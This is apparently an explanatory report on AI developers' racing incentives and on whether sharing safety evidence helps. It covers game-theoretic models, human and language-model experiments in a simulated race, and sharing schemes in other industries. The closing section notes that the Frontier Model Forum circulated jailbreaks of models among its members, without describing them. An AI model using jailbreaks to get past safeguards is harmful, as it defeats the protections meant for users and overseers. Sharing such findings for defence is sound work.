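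In the first version of the paper, from July 2026, Fudenberg and Koh call a firm's belief that its rival is rational "trust". They measure trust as odds, but it is easier to follow as the probability that the rival is willing to stop. Two willing firms can both stop at an agreed moment, each relying on the other to do the same, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows when it finds out.

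The table continues the same example, with trust at about 8 percent. Its entries are multiples of a firm's current annual profit. In the first two payoff columns, a willing rival stops at the agreed moment. In the next column, it carries on until it detects a stop, and in the last, nobody stops.

| Average detection lag | Stop at the agreed moment | Carry on until the rival's stop is confirmed | Stop first | Race forever |
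|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3 years** | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| **1 year** | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| **3 months** | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

With a three-year lag, stopping at the agreed moment is slightly better than waiting for proof, so a joint stop is possible. Racing forever is also an equilibrium, and which outcome occurs depends on what the firms expect of each other.

When the lag falls to one year, waiting for proof becomes the better choice. A firm that waits risks little if the rival has stopped, because it will soon find out, and it avoids being the only one to stop if the rival has not. But if both firms wait for proof, neither stops. Stopping first is still worth less than racing, so every equilibrium ends in disaster.

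With a lag of three months, a willing rival responds so quickly that stopping first is better than racing. Racing forever is therefore no longer an equilibrium, although in other equilibria the chance that two willing firms never stop can still be as high as 56 percent. That limit falls quickly as trust rises, to below half a percent if each firm thinks the other has a 50 percent chance of being willing.

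In this example, faster detection is harmful only when trust is between about 7 and 12 percent. Above that range, faster detection never rules out stopping. Below about 5 percent, the firms race to disaster however quickly they can detect a stop. These percentages are low because disaster is so close that even a small chance of avoiding it is worth a lot. If the hazard were 0.6, the minimum trust needed would be about 13 percent.

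Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used the phrase "trust, but verify" when he discussed the paper in his newsletter, Import AI (2026). In the model, that advice holds when verification is fast or trust is already high. Partial improvements in monitoring could do harm if firms that had relied on an agreed date now preferred to wait for confirmation.

The model also assumes that the danger ends when development does. That may not be true of AI, since people can steal or misuse a model long after its developer has finished it. In the first version of their paper, Fudenberg and Koh consider a hazard that stays at whatever level it has reached. A firm whose rival stands still then stops only if the proportional gain in profit from further progress is no more than

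λ′ / (r + λ)

where λ′ is the rate at which progress increases the hazard. Suppose the gain is 0.4 a year, r is 0.1 and λ′ is 0.1. If the hazard is already 0.1, the limit is 0.5 and the firm stops. If the hazard is already 0.4, the limit is 0.2 and the firm continues. It has less future profit left to protect, so a higher level of risk prolongs the race.

### The threat of a new race

A real developer that pauses can usually start again, which gives its rivals a reason to keep an agreement. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let each of two firms choose any speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time. Safety research advances at a constant speed, g, which is less than 1. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm's technology stays within the limit set by safety research. If both firms start at that limit, they can avoid all risk by developing at speed g, which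 the paper calls pacing.

One way for two firms to sustain a slower pace is for each to keep to it as long as it sees the other doing so, and to race forever after any violation. A firm considering speeding up must then weigh a temporary advantage against the danger of the race that would follow. The threat is credible at moderate levels of risk, even though racing hurts the firm that carries it out. Once its rival is racing, a firm that slowed down would lose market position and do little or nothing to reduce the danger.

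Suppose g is 0.5, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5 a year, its rival's progress lowers it at 0.25, and the discount rate is 0.3. Going beyond the safety limit brings a constant hazard. If that hazard is below 0.125 a year, the firms will not keep to a safe pace. If it is between 0.125 and 0.25 and each firm can see the other's progress, pacing and racing are both equilibria. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because a firm gives up less by keeping to the pace. If g were 0.8, for example, the two hazard thresholds would fall to 0.05 and 0.10.

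Hidden models weaken the threat, as noted earlier, because a rival cannot see a firm speed up. If new models stay inside the company for a time L before release, a firm that develops at speed 1 instead of g builds up a lead of

L(1 − g)

If release comes six months after development and g is 0.5, the lead is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 years, or three months of progress at full speed. The rival then races too, but it cannot catch up because both firms have the same top speed. In this example, until a disaster happens, the lead raises the cheat's profit about 6 percent above what it would earn in a level race.

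The longest delay the firms can tolerate depends heavily on the hazard. With the other numbers unchanged, pacing is sustainable with a delay of up to about three months if the hazard is 0.13, 14 months if it is 0.15, and four and a half years if it is 0.20. Above 0.25, pacing is sustainable whatever the delay, because a firm would rather stay at the safe pace than race ahead alone.

At a hazard of 0.13, a six-month delay rules out pacing. If an evaluator inside each company reported that company's progress to the other within a month, a firm that cheated could gain only half a month's lead, and pacing would be possible again. Both firms would benefit from committing to this, but their expected profits would be only about 3 percent higher than in a race, while everyone else would be spared a continuing risk of disaster. Firms that considered only their own profits might therefore be unwilling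 to pay much for monitoring.

Firms that reveal their progress may still race, because racing remains an equilibrium in this version of the model however short the delay. Restraint still requires them to expect each other to cooperate. But a lead does not have to start a permanent race. Fudenberg and Koh also describe an equilibrium in which the leader, if it is not too far beyond the safety limit, slows down or pauses until the laggard catches up, and then both keep to the safe pace.

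The information also has to be about speed. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 provides for safety audits but sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI. In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speeding up.

### A race that greater danger does not slow

Greater danger makes cooperation easier in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* but does not halt the race in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. The second paper, first released in December 2025, models two competitors that each decide whether to deploy a powerful AI system first or let the other do so. The system works with probability π and brings its owner a prize, V, at a cost of I. If it fails, each side loses D in the catastrophe, including the one that held back.

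Suppose the prize is 100, the cost is 20, the system has an 80 percent chance of working, and a catastrophe would cost each side 500. If the second competitor gets nothing, the expected payoffs are

Deploying first: 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 − 20 = −40

Waiting while the rival deploys: −0.2 × 500 = −100

Each competitor prefers to deploy, even though it expects to lose 40. If the loss from a catastrophe is 5,000 instead, the payoff is −940 for deploying first and −1,000 otherwise. Deploying first is still better by 60, because the expected loss from catastrophe is the same either way.

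The paper uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which competitors deploy despite an expected loss. If each side would lose 500 in a catastrophe, the range is 25 to 150. If each would lose 1,000, it is 25 to 275. Greater danger leaves the lower limit unchanged but widens the range of prizes for which deployment is irrational in terms of expected value. The paper concludes that even a smaller disaster that served as a warning would not slow the race.

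The paper contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that holds back from a first strike can preserve the peace, so waiting is worth about 0 instead of −100. With the same numbers, a first strike would be worthwhile only for a prize above 150, and that threshold would be higher if war were more destructive.

In the AI race, a competitor that waits expects its rival to deploy anyway, with the same chance of disaster. The harm from a catastrophe therefore cancels out when the competitor compares deploying with waiting, even if the second competitor gets a share of the prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, by contrast, a rival may respond to restraint with restraint of its own, which reduces the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* draws a similar contrast with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which competitors choose whether to cooperate before a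 race begins and enough danger can make cooperation stable.

A small change to the example shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose that if A waits, there is a probability q that B will hold back as well, and that both get 0 if neither deploys. Waiting is then better than deploying if q is greater than

(πV − I) / ((1 − π)D)

If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 500, A will wait only if it is more than 60 percent sure that B will wait too. If the loss would be 5,000, A needs to be only 6 percent sure. A credible warning that the danger is greater than A had thought can therefore persuade it to wait, but only if A sees some chance that B will do the same. If A sees no chance of that, it deploys however large the catastrophe would be.

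## Experiments with people and language models

The race models give conflicting predictions about whether greater danger makes competitors more careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people to run such a race in pairs.

Participants played in pairs, each as a technology company. In every round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Choosing Unsafe also earned 2.4 points that round against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, while choosing Safe earned 1 and 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it was expected to last nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

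A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The researchers varied only this maximum, and they told participants what it was. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished.

The table gives a player's expected points in a nine-round race under three patterns of play, and how often participants chose Unsafe after the first round.

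| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe choice against a rival who is always Safe | Participants' Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| **60%** | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| **90%** | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, two players who always choose Unsafe do slightly better than two who always choose Safe. At 90 percent, the two who always choose Unsafe lose almost everything, yet participants chose Unsafe more than half the time. This may be partly because, as the fourth column shows, a single Unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe, and a player loses little by making it even when the maximum risk is high.

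Before collecting any data, the researchers predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90 percent than at 60, and that people's willingness to gamble in a separate task would predict their choices in the race. Neither prediction held. The 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe more often. However, 69 percent of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group, and the difference in choices was not statistically significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

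### Responding to the rival

A rival's previous choice predicted people's choices better than the level of risk did. If the rival chose Unsafe in one round, the odds that a participant would choose it in the next more than doubled, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 70 percent. This gives some support to the models in which firms match each other's restraint. However, the link was only about half as strong in a second analysis that let each pair have its own general level of Unsafe play, perhaps because some pairs were more inclined to choose Unsafe from the start.

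The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe rose by about a third for each step a participant was behind. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out participants' first choices. After a participant's own Unsafe choice, being further behind was associated with lower odds of choosing Unsafe again. Because choosing Unsafe also moves a player ahead, it is hard to tell how being ahead affects later choices. The researchers did not assign anyone to lead or trail, and they describe the findings about rivals and position as exploratory.

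The experiment also cannot show how people would behave if one company's accident hurt everyone. A setback hurt only the winner, so participants had no reason to fear a rival's risk-taking except that it might help the rival win the race. The stakes were only a few pounds, and each participant decided alone, without a board, a safety team or a regulator.

The results cast doubt on whether better evidence of risk would change behaviour much. Participants knew the maximum risk exactly, yet they chose Unsafe only eight percentage points less often when it was 90 percent than when it was 10 percent. Sharing an uncertain estimate of the risk might change behaviour even less, at least in a race where a small lead is worth so much.

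### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues gave the same game to seven language models, as reported in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026). Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself, ten at each level of risk. The researchers compared the first five rounds with those of the human players.

| Player | Unsafe choices in rounds 1–5 |
|---|---|
| **GPT-5-nano** | 17% |
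| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 22% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 33% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 54% |
| **People** | 56% |
| **Gemini models (three)** | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but most of the difference between people and models doesn't show up in averages. When the researchers sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, people showed all eleven, Claude Opus 5 showed only two, and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three.

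Some models also reacted to risk far more sharply than people did. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was high, which is close to what two players would do to maximise their combined earnings. Gemini 3 Flash chose Unsafe 100 percent of the time at the lowest risk and 54 percent at the highest, while GPT-5-nano stayed between 12 and 15 percent at every risk level.

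The rival's last move was the best predictor of the next choice for both people and Claude Sonnet 5. It was almost useless for predicting GPT-5-nano's choices, which depended much more on the gap between the players. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33 percent when it was last. The pattern reversed when the prompt described the company's executive as fairly willing to take risks. Pham and colleagues suspect it reversed because a copy of the model that often plays Unsafe tends to end up in front.

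Among the models given such descriptions, replacing the most cautious of the six with the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's attitudes to risk, measured before the race, had almost no connection with how they played.

How well the models followed the game is also unclear. The researchers tested this in detail on a small model outside the main seven, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 percent. Its rate of Unsafe play ranged from zero to about a third depending on the story used to present the same game. The larger models may well have understood more, but the study does not establish that.

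These results are therefore a poor guide to what human executives would do, but they may be more useful for predicting decisions that companies delegate to AI. Two developers that took advice from the same model might act more alike than two human teams with the same evidence, because copies of a model vary much less than people do.

### Sharing in laboratory markets

In the race, everyone knew the risk, so participants had no information about it to share. Economists have run other experiments in which one firm knows something its rival does not, usually about costs or demand.

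Cason (1994), in *The Impact of Information Sharing Opportunities on Market Outcomes*, ran 15 sessions in which pairs of firms set prices. Only one firm in each pair would learn the true level of costs or demand, and the firms decided whether to share this information before anyone learned it. In theory, if the two products compete, firms should share information about demand and conceal information about costs that affect them both. If customers use the products together, firms should do the reverse. Participants met a new rival in every period, so they could not build a relationship.

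Many people found the right policy by trial and error rather than by working it out in advance. Average prices also mostly matched the theory, except that when costs were uncertain and customers used the products together, firms that shared information set prices as if they were cooperating. Cason acknowledges that real competitors meet repeatedly, which the experiment deliberately ruled out. An AI developer also has few chances to learn by trial and error whether it should have warned a rival.

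Repeated dealings seem to change how people use information. In *Information Sharing and Tacit Collusion in Laboratory Duopoly Markets*, Cason and Mason (1999) ran 45 laboratory markets in which the same two sellers met repeatedly while demand was uncertain. Sellers generally shared information, although Gal-Or's theory of firms that choose output predicts that they would not. They probably shared because they disliked uncertainty. Some also appeared to withhold information to punish a rival that would not cooperate on output. AI developers could likewise cut a rival off from a sharing scheme for breaking some other understanding.

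### Telling a rival bad news

*Voluntary Disclosure under Imperfect Competition* (Ackert, Church and Sankar, 1998) studied firms that decide whether to share information after seeing it, as AI developers usually do. In the experiment, 96 students played in pairs, half as managers and half as rivals, and earned an average of about $26. The cost of making one unit was equally likely to be 2, 4 or 6, and the price was 20 minus the pair's total output. A manager who learned the cost could reveal it or send a question mark, but could not lie. The rival then decided how much to produce.

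In six of the twelve sessions, both firms had the same cost. A high cost is then bad news for the whole industry, much as evidence of danger would be for AI developers. A manager gains by revealing a high cost, because the rival cuts its output in response, and by hiding a low one. The table shows how often managers revealed each cost.

| Chance that the manager knows the cost | Cost is 2 | Cost is 4 | Cost is 6 |
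|---|---|---|---|
| **70%** | 16% | 60% | 92% |
| **90%** | 57% | 75% | 100% |
| **100%** | 28% | 35% | 53% |

The first two rows roughly fit the theory, which predicts that managers will hide a cost of 2 and reveal the others. Rivals changed their output in the direction the theory predicts, but by too little. They produced about half a unit less when they learned that the cost was 6 than when they heard nothing, whereas the theory predicts a cut of about one unit.

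The unravelling argument predicts that managers will reveal every cost if everyone knows they are informed, but in the last row they revealed only 38 percent. Managers could have hidden a cost of 2 because rivals read too little into silence. That does not explain why they hid a cost of 6 almost half the time, because a manager with that cost does better by revealing it unless the rival already assumes the worst. Only eight people played managers in these sessions, so the result may partly reflect who happened to take part. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a developer will pass on bad news whenever it would gain by doing so.

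In the other six sessions, the news was about the manager's own costs. Managers revealed good and bad news about equally often, and rivals did not noticeably change their output. News about one firm's costs had less effect than news about conditions both firms faced.

Jansen and Pollak (2015) extended the design to pairs in which either firm might know something about demand. Their participants, too, often chose what to reveal based on how it would affect the rival, whether firms competed on price or output. These experiments don't test false warnings, because Ackert and colleagues allowed managers to withhold information but not to deceive.

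Sharing plans may help competitors coordinate more than sharing facts about past conduct does. Freitag, Roux and Thöni (2020), in *Communication and Market Sharing*, found that firms divided a market almost perfectly after a single non-binding message about their intentions. Exchanging detailed reports of their recent actions raised prices only slightly, even though the reports let firms identify and punish any that stopped cooperating. Two AI developers that told each other when they planned to pause might therefore coordinate more easily than two that only reported past conduct, although they would give up more by pausing than firms do by dividing a market.

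### Whether people treat silence as bad news

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the unravelling argument with pairs of participants. In each pair, a sender had private information and could disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Senders' expectations about receivers were accurate on average, so those who withheld information had good reason to think it would benefit them.

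Sheth, in *Disclosure of information under competition*, examined whether competition between senders would solve the problem. Disclosure was still incomplete.

In AI, customers who read too little into a developer's silence would be too confident in its product. A rival that read too little into the same silence could be too cautious, because a developer that had found something alarming would probably have said so. Neither group gets much of the feedback that helped people in the laboratory, since most test results never become public.

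### How to test pooling directly

The 2026 race experiments do not show whether pooling evidence about danger helps. They varied the risk, and players' positions changed during play, but no player had private information about the danger to share. In the market experiments, players did have private information, but it was about costs and demand. *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024) comes somewhat closer. Its participants chose how many of 15 cards to turn over, at a cost, before predicting whether most were red or green. Some competed for their pay, and some saw information about other participants' strategies or scores. But knowing how many cards someone else turned over does not reveal the colors of those cards.

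A direct test could have two players act as the developers in the earlier example, each testing a technology once and then deciding whether to deploy it, with the same chances of danger and error as before. In one group, each player would see only their own result, while in another the experimenter would show both results to both players. A safe deployment would earn one point, and a dangerous one would lose four points in some sessions and 1.5 in others.

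If people behave as in the earlier calculations, pooling should keep most dangerous technologies from being deployed when the loss is four points. When the loss is 1.5 points, it should stop none, and both players would deploy whenever either would have deployed alone. These differences would usually show up with about 20 dangerous technologies per group, but real participants would make more mistakes, so the experiment would need a larger sample. A third group could choose whether to share its results after seeing them, and a fourth could also report false results.

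Another version would add a race by letting evidence arrive over time and paying only the first player to invest. Bobtcheff and colleagues' model predicts that players who see each other's failed tests will invest sooner, and that bad projects will go ahead just as often. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) predicts that openness will make people more careful in a different setting, where players can keep trying a risky option and see each other's choices. When results are private, a player who sees the other persist suspects that the option has succeeded, and so keeps trying for longer. Players therefore try a bad option at least as often when results are private as when they are public.

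Running the experiment with and without a prize for being first would show whether shared evidence speeds people up because of the prize. The experimenter would need to hide each player's progress, or show it only to a separate group, to distinguish the effect of learning about danger from the effect of learning who is ahead.

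## What other industries' sharing schemes show

Companies in several industries already learn about one another's failures, sometimes because the law requires it. These cases are less controlled than laboratory experiments, but the decisions involve real products and far more money.

### How drug companies react to a rival's failure

Drug companies usually announce when they stop developing a drug, so researchers can see what competitors do next. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, followed 10,639 projects from 1997 to 2014, each one drug in trials for one disease. All had reached phase II, usually the first major test of whether a drug works.

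A rival drug's failure can encourage a company to continue developing its own drug by removing a competitor, but it can also discourage the company because it may suggest that its own drug will fail. To separate these effects, Krieger sorted failures by disease and by technology, meaning the molecule in the body that a drug acts on and what the drug does to it. The failure of a drug for the same disease but with a different technology mainly reduces competition, while the failure of a drug for another disease but with the same technology is mainly bad news about the technology.

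| Rival's failed project | Change in the rate at which companies dropped their own projects, within two quarters |
|---|---|
| **Same disease, same technology** | +109% |
| **Different disease, same technology** | +17% |
| **Same disease, different technology** | No significant change |

In an average quarter, companies dropped 1.2 percent of their projects. A 109 percent increase would bring that to about 2.5 percent, so most projects continued even after a very similar one failed. Still, this is some of the best direct evidence that shared bad news makes competitors act alike. In 2018, for example, Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacadostat had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of a similar drug, citing a competitor's failure, and Bristol-Myers ended three trials of its own version.

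Two similar drugs might also fail independently at about the same time. Krieger compared each project with others of the same age for the same disease and found no rise in terminations before the rival's announcement. The findings were similar for projects in their first 18 months of phase II, when few companies would have had trial results of their own.

Drug companies responded less to rivals' results when they had more evidence of their own. Those with drugs in phase III, the last stage of trials before approval, did not respond to rivals' phase II failures. An AI developer that has tested a nearly finished model might likewise give little weight to a rival's early results.

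Krieger estimates that without this learning, companies would have dropped about 5 percent fewer projects and spent over $2 billion more on trials they ended early. The study cannot show whether the companies were right to stop, and some of the abandoned drugs might have worked. Krieger also warns that companies may crowd into a technology because they expect to learn from each other's trials, and then abandon it together, leaving other approaches untested.

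### What happened when disclosure became compulsory

A US law passed in 2007 required companies to publish the results of many clinical trials, including unsuccessful ones. *Enhanced Information Disclosure and Drug Development* (Hsu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) found that companies suspended significantly more trials afterwards. According to a summary of the team's later work by the business school NEOMA, new drugs became safer, but there were fewer of them. If the companies that cut back had kept up with their peers, patients would have gained an estimated 7.6 million years of healthy life.

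The 2007 law exempted drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had never approved, and the FDA did little to enforce it. A stricter rule took effect in 2017. *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* (Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, 2025) found that companies then published results within two years for 75 percent of unsuccessful phase II trials, up from 60 percent. But companies also slowed down. The median phase II trial took about 900 days, up from 700, and the share of phase I trials that companies followed with another trial within a year fell from nearly 70 percent to less than half.

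Rising costs or new trial methods could explain some of this slowdown. However, after 2017 companies were also less likely to start a trial when similar trials had finished but their results had not yet been reported. This pattern did not exist before the rule, which suggests that companies had begun to wait for their rivals' results.

A numerical version of Cunningham and colleagues' model shows why they might. Suppose a trial costs 2, has a 30 percent chance of success, and leads to a drug worth 10. Running it now is worth 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1. A rival is already testing a related drug. If that drug succeeds, the company's own chance rises to 65 percent, and if it fails, the chance falls to 15 percent and the trial is no longer worthwhile. Waiting reduces the value of the project by a fifth, so it is worth

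0.8 × 0.3 × (0.65 × 10 − 2) = 1.08

if the rival discloses its result, and 0.8 if it does not. With a 60 percent chance of disclosure, waiting is worth 0.97 and the company starts now. With a 75 percent chance, waiting is worth 1.01 and the company waits.

In the preemption race, where tests were free and the winner took everything, disclosure made firms act sooner. Drug trials, by contrast, are expensive, so a rival's result can save a company a lot of money. Drug companies gain from being first, but several can profit from treating the same disease.

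The FDA can also enforce the disclosure rules, because it can fine companies that do not comply and decides which drugs they may sell. Publishing results reveals fairly little about which company is ahead, because companies already have to register their trials. Even so, competition discourages openness. Kao (2022), in *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition*, found that companies in more competitive markets were less likely to publish their results. Wang (2024) found that companies with more private knowledge to give away were less inclined to start new trials when they had to disclose failures.

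### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, after the pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, but according to NASA (2021), no system existed for passing the warning to other airlines.

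The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 to fill that gap. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, pays for it, but NASA runs it because NASA has no power to punish anyone. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send in reports. NASA removes the names of people and companies, looks for hazards, and publishes reports in a database that anyone can search.

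The FAA may not use a report filed with NASA against the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. Filing can also spare a pilot a penalty if the FAA learns of a violation another way. Pilots often file for this reason, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA. NASA received over 106,000 reports in 2023 and has never revealed a reporter's identity.

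US airlines also pool data recorded by their aircraft, through a 2007 FAA program called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. An airline can compare its own record with the industry's, for example on how often its aircraft approach a runway too fast, but it cannot see the record of any other named airline.

It is hard to tell how much safer these schemes have made flying. People choose whether to report to NASA, so a rise in reports of a problem may mean only that more people are reporting it. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an online reference article, warns against treating the number of reports as a reliable statistic. Flying also became safer for other reasons. After the TWA crash, for example, the FAA required large airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. The best argument for the reporting system may still be the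 TWA crash, which happened after a warning never reached the airline.

Airlines compete, but they are not racing for a single prize, and a report of a confusing instruction from air traffic control reveals little about which airline is ahead. A regulator supports the scheme but does not find out who filed a report. Anonymity would be harder to arrange in AI, because there are many thousands of pilots but only a handful of AI developers, and the details of a test might be enough to identify one of them. Publishing a report about a weakness in an AI model could also help someone exploit it.

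### Peer review in nuclear power

US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. INPO describes its work in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published in May 2026. Every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has always been a member of INPO.

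About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant. For a full review, the team has usually had 18 to 25 experts, including staff from other operators. They watch people at work, test control-room crews on simulated emergencies, and compare what they see with standards that often go beyond legal requirements. The team gives the plant a score from 1 to 5 and presents its findings to the operator's chief executive. If an operator does not fix serious problems, INPO can take the matter to its board of directors and eventually suspend its membership.

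Other operators do not see a plant's detailed results, but they receive reports on accidents, equipment failures and good practice across the industry. INPO expects them not to use this information for competitive advantage. Confidentiality helps INPO get frank answers from staff, but if INPO learns that an operator has broken federal rules and not reported it, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out.

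INPO also sends its evaluations to the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and the results affect operators' premiums. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each reactor site. INPO membership is formally voluntary, but Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

Nuclear plant operators have a strong reason to care about each other's safety. A serious accident at one plant could bring public opposition and stricter rules for all of them. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, they also share the cost of damage that exceeds the responsible plant's insurance. Suppose an accident at another plant would cost an operator 500, and a warning from that operator would lower the chance of the accident by one percentage point. Giving the warning saves the operator 5 on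 average, so it should do so unless helping the other plant would cost it more than 5 in lost business.

A shared reputation does not solve the whole problem, because each operator may hope the others will be careful enough to protect the industry's name. INPO's scores and their effect on insurance make neglect more expensive for the operator responsible.

US nuclear plants have a good record. At the end of 2024, the median plant could produce more than 93 percent of its maximum output, and worker accident rates were near record lows. Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) reports that the NRC gave 90 of 95 reactors its highest rating. But there are no similar US operators outside INPO to compare its members with. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade body, NEI, credits the NRC and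 the operators as well as INPO.

Nuclear operators are not racing to build something first, and many sell electricity in different regions. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps data about power markets out of the exchange, so members learn little about each other's competitive position. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can penalise an operator that INPO fails to persuade. In 2010, a White House commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered recommending a similar institute for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

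### Thin contributions in cybersecurity

Banks, hospitals, power companies and others exchange warnings about cyberattacks through information sharing and analysis centres, usually one for each industry. Members seem to have strong reasons to take part, because they face the same attackers and a warning about a new attack reveals more about the attacker than about the company that noticed it.

Many organisations nevertheless share little. Lawfare reports that most have not joined a formal sharing group, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, acknowledges that some members take more than they give but still receive all the benefits. *Rethinking FS-ISAC* (2013), a working paper about the US financial industry's sharing centre, argues that the membership rules of many such groups can lead to members free-riding on others' reports, or to nobody sharing at all.

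Suppose ten banks belong to a centre, and each has one useful report. A bank that sends its report loses 2 in staff time and possible embarrassment, and the report is worth 1 to each of the other nine. If all share, each bank gains 9 − 2 = 7. But a bank that sends nothing while the others share gains 9, so each prefers to stay silent. The centre could let banks read reports only if they contribute, so that a silent bank would gain nothing. A bank could then send something trivial at a loss of 0.1 and gain 8.9. The centre therefore has to judge the quality of contributions as well as count them.

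Reciprocity also matters to the people who share. *To share or not to share* (Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 262 members of a Swiss centre. Members tended to share more if they had a positive attitude to sharing and expected something in return, such as useful information or recognition. The survey cannot show that these expectations caused them to share.

Companies had long said they were reluctant to share because they feared lawsuits. In 2015, the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act protected them from liability for sharing information about threats and exempted that sharing from antitrust law. The law seems to have made little difference. Mermoud and colleagues cite reviews that found that people were still reluctant to share despite several laws meant to encourage or require it, and that some tried to get around the rules. Legal risk may have been a real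 obstacle, but removing it did not give companies a reason to contribute.

The companies in cybersecurity sharing centres were not competing for a single prize, and their warnings revealed little about who was ahead, although admitting that an attack had succeeded could embarrass a company. Most centres had no regulator or insurer that could make members contribute. Cybersecurity is therefore a discouraging precedent for voluntary exchanges in AI, where sharing often does more harm to a company's competitive position.

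### Which of these conditions AI developers meet

AI developers most resemble drug companies. They gain a lot by being first, but several can make money at once, and they often use similar methods, so one developer can learn about its own project from another's failure. If they respond as drug companies do, a warning about a specific training method should affect them much more than general news that a rival's model has failed.

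But a drug company that learns of a rival's success must still complete its own trials and get FDA approval before it can sell anything, whereas an AI developer may be free to act on good news at once, as in the preemption race. The slowdown in drug trials is therefore weak evidence that disclosure would slow AI development.

AI developers can exchange reports of attempts to steal their models much as banks exchange warnings about hackers. Results from tests of dangerous abilities reveal more about which developer is ahead, so developers are likely to share these results least in a voluntary exchange, even though they may be the most important.

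It is less clear how far AI developers share a reputation. Customers can easily see when one model does a task better than another, and they switch. Serious safety failures are rarer, so a developer may find it hard to prove that its own model is safer, and customers may lose trust in AI generally. A large accident could also lead governments to restrict every developer. After a smaller one, customers might move to a rival, so the rival would have less reason to warn the developer beforehand.

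AI developers could copy some of INPO's methods, such as regular reviews whose results affect the price of insurance. Staffing the reviews would be harder. INPO expected to borrow about 650 people from the industry for short assignments in 2025. A nuclear operator loses little by letting a competitor's engineer watch its control room, but an AI developer that let a rival's researchers examine an unreleased model could give away much of its lead. AI reviews would therefore probably need reviewers who do not work for any developer.

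## What AI companies have told one another

AI developers already have something like the centres banks use to share information about hackers. The Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023, runs a private channel where members can warn one another. Developers have also tested a rival's models, published accounts of their own accidents, and reported discoveries to the US government. Rivals learn no more from public announcements than anyone else does.

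### The Forum's private channel

The Forum announced its information-sharing agreement on March 28, 2025, after all its members had signed. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director told a House subcommittee that all six current members take part: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither xAI, which makes Grok, nor any Chinese developer is a member.

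Sharing under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement is voluntary, and only members receive what others share. The Forum first tried a more limited form of sharing, according to its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It alerted researchers at the other companies to several jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) that Anthropic had published, and to OpenAI's reports on threats.

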